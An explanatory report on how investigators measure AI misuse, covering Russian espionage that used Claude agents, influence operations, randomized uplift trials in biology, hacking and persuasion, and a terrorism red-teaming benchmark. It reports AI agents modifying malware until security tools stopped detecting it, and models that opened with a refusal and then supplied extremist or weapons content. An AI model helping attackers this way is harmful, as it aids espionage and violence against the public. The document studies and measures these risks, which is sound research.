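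Anthropic described the same campaign in September, as part of a wider espionage operation it had found through the group's use of Claude. It said its attribution was "consistent with" public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, and that one operator was a Russian speaker with the online name JackPoterz. Anthropic's account adds less support than a separate investigation would, because the two attributions may rest partly on the same evidence. Microsoft had thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, and Anthropic then referred to public reporting that included Microsoft's.

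The companies' observations of the attacks are more independent of each other than their attributions are, and the observations fit together well. Microsoft did not know how the attackers had got into the hotel networks, but suspected from the similar equipment that they had reached a shared service. Anthropic found that the attackers had compromised at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels. Microsoft found malware posing as a "Cloud Sync Service", and Anthropic's list of the group's malware includes a program called CloudSyncSvc.

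Evidence from the victims was misleading about whom the spies were targeting, because everyone who used the Wi-Fi was exposed, whether or not the spies were interested in them. Capraro and colleagues saw affected travellers from finance, law, healthcare and retail, and concluded that the spies were after business travellers in general. Anthropic could see that they were especially interested in people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers.

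Investigators also learn less about AI use from victims' systems. Microsoft said that the group used AI in a significant part of its operations. But for one program, its evidence was unusually consistent explanatory comments in the code, which suggested that the author might have had AI help, though a tidy human programmer could have written them too. Anthropic could read the requests, so it did not have to infer AI use from the code.

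According to Anthropic, the group used AI to research targets, build malware and phishing sites, run commands on victims' systems and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also checked whether security products had begun to detect the malware and, if so, modified it until they no longer detected it. People chose each target and otherwise stepped in mainly to refine the AI's instructions.

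Midnight Blizzard stole email from at least eight organizations through one of its phishing platforms, along with the development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. These thefts are substantial, but the group was capable of espionage long before it had Claude. Microsoft dates the group's use of the same kind of phishing to August 2024 and saw nothing fundamentally new in the technique.

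Anthropic thinks the main gain was speed, because a group that can repair its malware automatically may, "at least in theory", stay ahead of the defenders who detect it. Measuring that gain would require knowing how long the group took to repair its malware before it had AI, and how many more victims it reached because repairs were faster. Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. Its evidence of uplift is mainly analysts' judgements about how many people such work used to require.

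Microsoft and ReliaQuest also have commercial interests, since both follow their findings with advice to use their own security products. Their published indicators partly offset this, because a rival company can search its customers' networks for the same addresses and report whether it finds them.

News coverage has exaggerated the success of both espionage campaigns. CyberScoop wrote that the Chinese group had breached at least 30 organizations, but Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of break-ins among about 30 targets. Later, CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* said the Russian campaign had "hit" more than 20 organizations, but Anthropic's figure includes some that the group had only scouted or planned to attack.

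Anthropic gives the numbers of targets and breaches for another case, a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Working alone with AI agents, the activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and also built a search site that exposed people connected with a political movement. This case may matter more for judging uplift than the Russian one, because a lone activist has no intelligence service that could do the work without AI. It would help to know how skilled the activist was beforehand.

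### An influence operation and its audience

Influence operations leave more public traces than espionage because they publish material for people to read. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user whom the company linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report that showed the campaign had gone ahead anyway.

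OpenAI searched for a hashtag mentioned in the status report and found it on several websites. Hardly anyone had seen the posts. The campaign's YouTube videos it found had at most four views each, most of the posts on X had no likes or replies, and the most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. Some evidence had probably disappeared, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

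The user's other reports describe a much larger effort, which the user called "cyber special operations". It employed 300 people in one province and had similar teams elsewhere. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, got over 300 shares or comments. Officials have a reason to exaggerate success when they write to superiors, so this admission of poor results is fairly believable.

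Evidence beyond the user's own claims supports the link to Chinese law enforcement. The reports described a website that OpenAI had connected in 2024 to Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda network. Meta had already attributed that network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. However, OpenAI could not confirm everything the user claimed.

In 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese officers of using fake accounts to harass dissidents abroad and of breaking into their online meetings. The ChatGPT user later described very similar methods, so the police had apparently developed many of them without ChatGPT. The officials also managed without ChatGPT in October 2025, when they carried out the plan after it refused to help. They may have used another model, since the user's reports mention DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models, running on the police's own computers.

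View counts are a poor measure of harm when an operation aims to frighten one person. The user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up. Operators also claimed to have filed thousands of false complaints against a dissident named Hui Bo to get X to restrict his account. X had restricted it by late November 2025, but OpenAI could not establish why.

Other operations reached more people, mostly because they already had an audience. Users linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers to its main Telegram channel, generated seven posts with a single request to ChatGPT. Six of them appeared on X under different accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. Since the posts all came from the same request, OpenAI reasonably concluded that the number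 of followers mattered more than the use of AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate such operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far material spreads between communities, platforms and mainstream media. The Rybar operation reached the top of Category Three. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) placed a false research institute at the lower end of the same category, with most of its Telegram channels having 10,000 to 20,000 followers. Its operators had used ChatGPT mainly for promotional posts and had copied most of the sampled articles on its website from real scholars. Anthropic rated the radio operation in the Central African Republic Category Four because a real station broadcast its material every day. These ratings don't measure whether the material changed anyone's mind, which persuasion experiments can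 test.

Commercial interest can also affect these investigations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that blamed data centres for higher electricity prices, and others that falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI needs data centres, so it benefits if people associate criticism of them with foreign propaganda. To its credit, OpenAI rated the activity in Category One, the lowest, and called the American debate about data centres legitimate.

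### What one company cannot see

Threat actors often use more than one model. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), they may use different ones at different stages of their work. A company that sees only requests for translation or bug fixes may not recognize an attack, or may underestimate what AI contributed to it. It also cannot see what a group does with an open-weight model on the group's own computers.

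Some misuse happens in the accounts of honest customers. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. This looks to the provider at first like the key owner's activity. A count of banned accounts can therefore miss these cases, and banning the customer would punish one of the victims.

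Nobody knows how many malicious accounts go undetected, but comparing two separate lists could give a rough estimate. Suppose an AI company knows of 40 groups that use its model for attacks, security firms know of 30 from victims' systems, and 12 are on both lists. The company has then found 12 of the firms' 30 groups, or 40%. If it has found the same share of all groups, the total is about 100. This works only if the company and the firms search independently. If the firms tip the company off about six groups it had missed, its list grows to 46 and the overlap to 18. The same calculation then gives about 77, even though the actual number of groups hasn't changed. Sharing tips helps companies stop attacks, but it makes it harder to estimate how many groups they have missed.

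## What do controlled uplift studies measure, and what have they found?

Anthropic could read what Midnight Blizzard asked Claude to do, but nobody could observe the same spies doing the same work without AI. Controlled uplift studies use volunteers to compare work done with and without AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label, partly because the word suggests that AI helped, and researchers are trying to find out whether it did.

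### How the Active Site trial worked

Hong and colleagues ran their trial of 153 novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology. None had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. A computer program randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76, the control group, to use only the internet.

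Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't. They may be better with computers or more determined to finish, and such differences could explain a better result with AI if participants chose their own group. With random assignment, these differences arise only by chance, even in traits that nobody measured, and statisticians can calculate how large they tend to be.

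Both groups worked alone for four hours a day, five days a week, from late June to late August 2025. People in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. The control group could search the web, watch YouTube and read forums, but the organizers blocked AI tools. Neither group could message other people for help.

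The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The staff who tested the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome as completing all three of the middle tasks. Registration stops researchers from making many comparisons and then presenting the most impressive one as the main result.

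### Four of 77 and five of 76

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, or 5.2%, and so did five of the 76 without it, or 6.6%. The risk ratio is the first share divided by the second:

(4/77) ÷ (5/76) = 0.0519 ÷ 0.0658 ≈ 0.79

A ratio of 1 would mean the groups did equally well. The people with AI were about four fifths as likely to finish, but this ratio is based on only nine successes across both groups. If two more people had finished with AI and two fewer without it, the shares would have been 6/77 and 3/76, and the ratio would have been almost 2.

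A confidence interval expresses this fragility. The usual textbook method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error (a measure of how much it would vary by chance from one trial to the next) is

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

The natural logarithm of 0.79 is about −0.24. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −1.51 and 1.04, which convert back to ratios of 0.22 and 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a method that works better with small counts and got an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio.

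That interval includes both a serious handicap and a large benefit from AI. The control group's completion rate was 6.6%. A ratio of 0.24 would mean that AI cuts that rate to 1.6%, perhaps because novices trust wrong answers, and a ratio of 2.62 would mean that AI raises it to 17%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 1/4 and 1/5 in the formula, whose denominators are the numbers of successes, so recruiting more people would have narrowed the interval only if more of them had finished.

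Hong and colleagues had expected many more participants to finish, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At those rates, 75 people in each group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But only 6.6% of the control group finished. From that baseline, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an increase to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting an increase to about 17%.

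Outside forecasters were also too optimistic about the novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report the survey's forecasts as 12% without AI and 27% with it.

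Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is reasonable if it refers to how many people finished. Four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true completion rate of roughly 2% to 13%, so the forecast of 27% was clearly too high for these novices using these models for eight weeks. The conclusion is less convincing if it refers to the ratio of completion rates with and without AI, since AI could have more than doubled a very low rate. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for the AI testing organization METR (2026), says the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

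### Cell culture and partial progress

AI seems to have helped most with keeping cells alive. In the AI group, 68.8% managed this, compared with 55.3% of the control group (a risk ratio of 1.25). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 6% of the time (p = 0.059), just above the conventional 5% limit. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

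The gap was wider among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Of these, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it (p = 0.025). But participants chose whether to keep attending, so this comparison loses some of the protection of random assignment. If AI had led weaker students to give up, the comparison would overstate how much it helped. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately. If AI had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

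People with AI also got further in the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps in total, and for 21 of the steps, the share of people who got that far was higher in the AI group. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would give, because anyone who fails an early step also misses all the later ones. In a statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

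Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also used a model that combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is right, was 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but there may be none. They had not registered this analysis beforehand, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

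The participants' own opinions give reason to be cautious about relying on what users say. By the end, participants without AI had become more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI thought it less helpful than they had at first. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Participants who used AI more were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

### Clumsy hands or wrong answers

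Many readers took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. If they are right, better models might make little difference. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders, 2026) tested this explanation against the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

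In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection before assembling them. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Only 12 succeeded, so the lab work seemed to be the obstacle. But a closer look showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four others used the wrong method, which left 29 of the 60 who could have succeeded.

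The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab work. Still, a model could have chosen the pieces by itself, and the models often chose wrongly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The share of AI-using attempts that get usable help (*g* in the chain from attempts to harm) has probably risen since the trial, but the old transcripts can't show how many more novices would now finish.

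### Why 4.16 does not mean four times as accurate

Novices gained much more from AI when they did all their work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems, with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had a technical background and could program, were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and mostly did one task each. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it.

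Zhang and colleagues say that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase. The label on the interval shows that 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is why it is higher than the ratio of the two accuracy figures, 17 divided by 5, or 3.4.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. At 5% accuracy the odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, and odds of 0.219 correspond to an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, or 18%. People with AI were therefore about 3.6 times as accurate. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies when success is rare, but the two move apart as success becomes common:

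| Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI, if the odds ratio is 4.16 | Ratio of accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 94% | 1.2 |

The correction doesn't change the conclusion that AI helped a great deal with these problems. Novices with AI did better than experts without it on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had experts' scores.

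Participants in both this study and the laboratory trial mainly used models from mid-2025, so newer models can't explain why AI helped so much more here. The difference in tasks is a better explanation, because a novice can copy a model's answer into a form but has to carry out a laboratory procedure by hand.

AI gave no advantage on one set of problems. Every participant received the key scientific paper for a virology task, and average scores were 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI would have helped most with finding the right source, which participants already had. Missing instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less certain. If they are right, AI would help less when someone already has good sources or a knowledgeable friend.

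Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards hardly hindered the participants. The models in this study could refuse, and 89.6% of the people who used them gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. In their summary, the researchers describe participants as "reporting" little difficulty, which is a stronger claim. Participants who never mentioned safeguards may not have encountered any, because a test question can look much more innocent than a request from someone planning an attack.

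### Planning an attack on paper

Researchers can't let volunteers carry out an attack, so several studies have asked people to write a plan and experts to grade it. In an early example, published in 2024, the research institute RAND assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack with or without AI and found no significant difference (p = 0.64). With so few teams, the study could have missed even a fairly large effect. Gupta and colleagues note that the models dated from the summer of 2023, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

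In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar trial before releasing Claude Opus 4, and reported that participants who had the model scored 2.53 times as high as those who had only the internet. Zhang and colleagues say that Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also criticize earlier studies of this kind for having as few as eight to ten participants. One unusually able person can greatly change the average of such a small group, so the 2.53 could easily have been much lower or higher with different volunteers. Because it is a ratio of scores, it also doesn't mean that plans made with the model were 2.53 times as likely to work, and a higher-scoring plan may still contain an error that would make it fail.

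Gupta and colleagues ran a far larger study for Amazon, with 527 usable sets of plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The participants had some scientific education but no degree in the subject. In each field, one group planned with an unreleased model from the start, and another used only a search engine. A third group used only a search engine on the first day, then revised its plans with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

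Gupta and colleagues called an effect material only if it was statistically significant, equaled at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan with AI and when they revised one. Only the radiological plans met this test. AI improved some operational parts of revised chemical weapons plans but not the science, and it gave no material uplift for biological or nuclear weapons. Amazon then changed the model, and it no longer exceeded the limits in a repeat of the tests.

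The quality of the model's instructions was a poor guide to uplift. Experts rated 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones as containing instruction at expert level or above, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. One possible reason is that people planning a chemical attack could find equally useful instructions with a search engine, in which case the model would have added little.

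Requiring an effect to appear in both comparisons makes false alarms less likely, but it also means that the finding can be "no material uplift" even when there is a real effect of, say, 8% of the scale. The requirement also compensates for a weakness in the design. Nobody revised a plan on the second day without AI, so the revised plans could be better partly because of the extra day of work. The comparison between people who started with AI and people who never had it doesn't have this problem.

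### A hacking trial that aged quickly

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND to run a similar trial for hacking. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 participants, about half of them with AI tools, attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the uplift was not statistically significant and that participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with AI.

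A trial can't detect much uplift on a task that nearly everyone fails. A participant who used AI to go from understanding nothing to solving nine tenths of a challenge would still score zero. The results on the hard challenges show that AI did not turn these participants into capable hackers, but they can't show whether it brought them closer.

Sperisen and colleagues published their account of the trial in June 2026, together with a test of newer AI agents. By then they no longer thought the trial described the current danger. They concluded that the AI of April 2026 had made hacking abilities much more widely available than 2025 models had, even to people without expertise. The newer agents came only three months after the trial's last sessions.

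The company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents in its hacking competition with 958 that did not (Mitchell, 2026, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*). Experienced teams did considerably better with AI, and less skilled teams did worse. The sample is much larger than RAND's, but this was not a randomized trial. AI may confuse beginners, or the weakest beginners may have been the most likely to rely on it. Adding more teams without random assignment would not show which explanation is right.

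### Experiments on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, talked with a randomly assigned human or AI persuader, and rated it again. Other participants talked with a chatbot about something unrelated, to show how much ratings would change without an attempt to persuade them.

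The AI models beat every kind of human persuader. They moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, while talking with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

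The AI models' advantage seems to have come mostly from how much they wrote. They wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. An influence operation that already employs hundreds of people would therefore gain mainly by writing more.

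Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The persuasive effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

A more basic problem is that the participants were paid to have the conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot as they like. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group had an unmodified chatbot. The third group also had an unmodified chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which AI openly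 tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of a chatbot's covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single open conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. If only one person in 20 would have such a conversation in ordinary life, for example, the average shift across the population would be about one point, but an experiment that assigns everyone to a conversation would still measure 21. However, the covert result comes from one policy, and a chatbot might have more influence on a subject its users raise every day.

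*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and argues that the experimental results have not carried over to the real world at all. The lack of visible cases is some evidence for this, but a successful case would be hard to recognize, because nobody could pick out a shift of one or two points among everything else that moves public opinion during an election. The experiment by Velez and colleagues is stronger evidence of a gap between the laboratory and ordinary life, because it had a control group.

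### Can volunteers stand in for attackers?

The volunteers in these studies differ from real threat actors in several ways, which don't all bias the results in the same direction. The first is motivation. In the Active Site trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and Hong and colleagues counted them as failures. A committed attacker might carry on for years. More time would probably raise completion rates both with and without AI. It might favour AI users, who had got further in the tasks they did not finish, or it might equally let the other group catch up.

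The volunteers also worked openly in an equipped laboratory with the materials at hand, whereas an attacker has to obtain materials and hide the work. Real completion rates would probably be lower for that reason, with or without AI. Gupta and colleagues gave their participants an imaginary attacker's life history and motives, which may have led to more realistic plans, but the students still had no reason to fear arrest.

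The rule against messaging other people suits a study of lone novices, but many dangerous people work with others. Boko Haram's units had foreign trainers to show them how to use chatbots. A group with good teachers might get more out of a model than a lone student can, or it might need the model less because it can ask the teachers.

Prior experience may matter most in determining how much a user gains from AI. The former fighters described bomb-makers asking chatbots about a trade they already knew. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that earlier experience changed the benefit, but they had admitted only beginners, so their study was unlikely to detect such an effect. METR wants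 trials with teams of experts but warns that these will be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

A difference between volunteers and attackers can also affect one measure of uplift and not another. Suppose AI makes everyone 1.2 times as likely to succeed. Students who succeed 5% of the time without it would succeed 6% of the time with it, a gain of one percentage point, while skilled attackers would go from 50% to 60%, a gain of ten points. Applying the students' ratio to the attackers would give the right answer, but applying the students' one-point gain would underestimate *d*, the change in the chance of success, by a factor of ten. Nobody knows whether either measure stays constant from students to attackers, so forecasters have to state which one they assume does.

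The models in these studies may also be more helpful than the ones attackers can use. Active Site's participants had models without safety classifiers, and Amazon's had a model that the company had not yet released. These choices make sense for testing what a model could do for someone who gets past its safeguards, but they overstate the help that an ordinary user of the public version would get.

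### Results that arrive late

Participants in Active Site's trial finished in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on each new model are still a good guide, which would shorten the delay but not remove it.

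The models keep improving. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* on 2 December 2026 that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest hacking exercise AISI had built. The participants in RAND's trial used tools at least ten months older. The 2025 trials are a useful baseline, particularly for how rarely novices succeed without AI, but they give no reassurance about the models of late 2026.

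### Why the control group is worth the trouble

Defenders of these trials can accept these objections and still argue that no other design isolates the model's effect. Fighters, hackers and spies have motives and skills that students lack, but researchers who study them see only what they did with AI, not what they would have done without it. A trial randomly assigns people to work with or without the model, so the two groups otherwise differ only by chance.

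The cell-culture task shows why a control group matters. In the AI group, 53 of 77 people kept their cells alive. Someone who interviewed only those 53 would have heard from novices who asked a chatbot for help and then learned a difficult laboratory skill in a few weeks, and every account could have been true. But 42 of the 76 people without AI also succeeded. At that rate, about 43 people in the AI group would have succeeded without it, so AI probably made the difference for about ten of the 53.

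## What does red-teaming show about the help adversaries could get?

A trial like Active Site's needs volunteers, a laboratory and months of work. Red-teamers question the model themselves, so they can test a new model within days of its release. They learn mostly about *g*, the share of AI-using attempts in which the model gives usable help. Their tests provide little evidence about *d*, the change in the chance of success, because nobody carries out the attack.

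### From a threat to a score

Red-teamers first choose a threat, for example a lone attacker who wants to build a bomb. They write requests that such a person might make, send them to the model and grade the replies.

Red-teaming replies are hard to grade because a model may refuse and then answer anyway, or give a confident answer that is wrong. Some graders record only whether the model complied, while others also judge how accurate or dangerous the answer is. When there are thousands of replies, researchers often use another AI model to grade them, and its mistakes matter most when harmful replies are rare. Suppose the grader misjudges 10% of harmful replies and 10% of harmless ones. If half of all replies are harmful, the errors cancel and the measured rate is 50%, but if only 2% are harmful, the measured rate is about 12%.

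Expert red-teamers adapt their requests to the model's responses, and some get help from the company that made it. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI worked with the British institute AISI to test the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with no safeguards and internal policy guidance, according to CyberScoop. Testers with this access can compare the help a model gives with and without its safeguards.

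Outsiders learn much less from what companies publish about their own tests. GNET notes that Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentions extremism as a red-teaming scenario, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 lists it as a category of disallowed content. Neither company defines extremism in these documents, so readers can't tell whether the two tested for the same thing.

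A fixed benchmark gives every model the same requests, which makes it easy to compare models and repeat the test. But it doesn't allow follow-up questions when an answer is evasive, and a good score may only mean the company had prepared for those requests. Journalists and campaigners usually open ordinary accounts, so they test the product the public uses, including any filters the company has added around the model. Their tests tend to be small, and they may prefer scenarios that make a good story.

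### A benchmark for terrorism

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which also runs the tracker of public cases, published what it describes as the first AI benchmark specifically for terrorist and violent extremist misuse. The testers put almost 2,500 requests to 27 models, covering 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse the organization had listed. Each request was a single message in English, and the testers did not attempt jailbreaks or try again after a refusal.

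The models fully refused 57% of the requests. In another 15% of replies, they opened with a refusal or warning and then supplied the content anyway. Counting those replies as refusals would raise the refusal rate to 72%. The testers judged that around a third of all replies gave usable uplift. If none of the full refusals did, that is about three quarters of the remaining replies.

Refusal rates varied a lot by subject. According to Tech Against Terrorism, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms. They complied with roughly two thirds of requests about operational security, a subject that takes up much of Islamic State's technical advice to supporters.

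The overall refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions. Suppose a benchmark has two kinds of question, and models refuse the first kind 80% of the time and the second 33% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is about 57%. It rises to 71% if four fifths of the questions are of the first kind and falls to 42% if four fifths are of the second, even though the models are equally safe in all three cases.

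The testers also asked for the same technical content with different stated purposes. Models complied 17% of the time when the purpose was openly harmful and 42% of the time when it was research. Some of this difference is desirable, because terrorism researchers need answers that terrorists should not get. But a chatbot usually can't check what a user tells it, and few attackers have a reason to reveal their plans, so the 42% figure is probably the better guide to how often models would help an attacker who hides their purpose.

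Averages across the 27 models are hard to apply to any real attacker. Only four of the models were closed, and each model counted equally, however many people used it. Most of the chatbots that former Boko Haram members named run on closed models. If closed models refuse more often than the others, the average overstates what those users would get from a single request. But an attacker can try other models until one answers. Even if models refuse 80% of explosives requests, about five of the 27 might answer any given request.

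Other people had removed the safety training from two of the open-weight models, which raised the overall share of useful replies. Even if every request these two complied with produced usable help, leaving them out would lower that share only from about 33% to about 28%, so the finding that ordinary models often help does not depend on them.

The ranking of individual models is less certain. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Each model responded to only about 90 requests, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Small gaps between neighbouring models could easily be due to chance.

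### What a web search would have found

To judge uplift, the testers had an AI agent run web searches equivalent to each request and gather what a competent person could find in a similar time. They then graded the model's reply by how much it added beyond what the agent found. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content, they also considered the reply's accuracy.

This is better than counting refusals because it includes a counterfactual. If a model complies but only explains what is on the first page of search results, the test counts no uplift. But the result depends on how well the imagined searcher can search. An AI agent may search better than an impatient teenager, in which case the test understates what the teenager gains from a chatbot. The agent may also miss a manual that members of an extremist group share privately, in which case the test overstates what they gain.

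Anyone who can run one of the two stripped models has a model that answers almost every request, so the right comparison for them is with that model rather than a search engine.

On weapons and explosives, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what the public could easily find, and nine gave accurate, usable procedures. A model that is asked many questions can give at least one such answer even if it rarely does so. If it had a 3% chance each time, 25 questions would produce at least one about 53% of the time. The result shows that many models could give dangerous answers, but a user who asked only one question would usually not have received one.

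The comparison with web searches is also only between texts, and in Amazon's trial, expert-level instructions did not always lead to materially better plans.

### Are the figures a lower bound?

Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a "deliberately conservative floor" and says the real-world risk is higher, since its test used only single questions in English and covered only a small part of its list of misuses.

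The argument holds for getting an answer, because a real user who is refused can keep trying or switch to another model. If each try had an independent 30% chance of success, three tries would produce the answer 66% of the time. In practice the tries are not independent, because a model that refuses once may well refuse again for the same reason. Each try also gives the company another chance to notice the user and close the account, but that doesn't take away any answers the user already has.

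This argument is weaker for the average across all kinds of misuse. Models may guard against the roughly 125 untested kinds better or worse than the 26 tested ones, so including them could move the average in either direction. The effect of language is also uncertain, because a model may refuse less reliably in a language that its company has tested less, but its answers may also be worse in that language.

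The figures also aren't a lower bound on correct help, because the testers considered accuracy only in some fields. In the others, a reply could count as useful and still contain a mistake that someone would discover only by following it. A longer conversation gives the user more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

The figures are even less of a guide to harm. A third of replies could be useful whether they led to many additional attacks or none. A benchmark of replies measures neither the number of attackers nor their chance of success, so it can't establish that the risk is higher than the figures suggest, though Tech Against Terrorism may well be right that it is.

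Some researchers have begun to test longer exchanges. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark, built with the Christchurch Call Foundation, that simulates whole conversations, including some where the user glorifies terrorist attacks. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports that the foundation has since tested 11 chatbots for the risk that they would help radicalize someone. Radicalization could increase the number of attempts (*N*), which tests of technical help don't measure.

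### Models that cannot refuse

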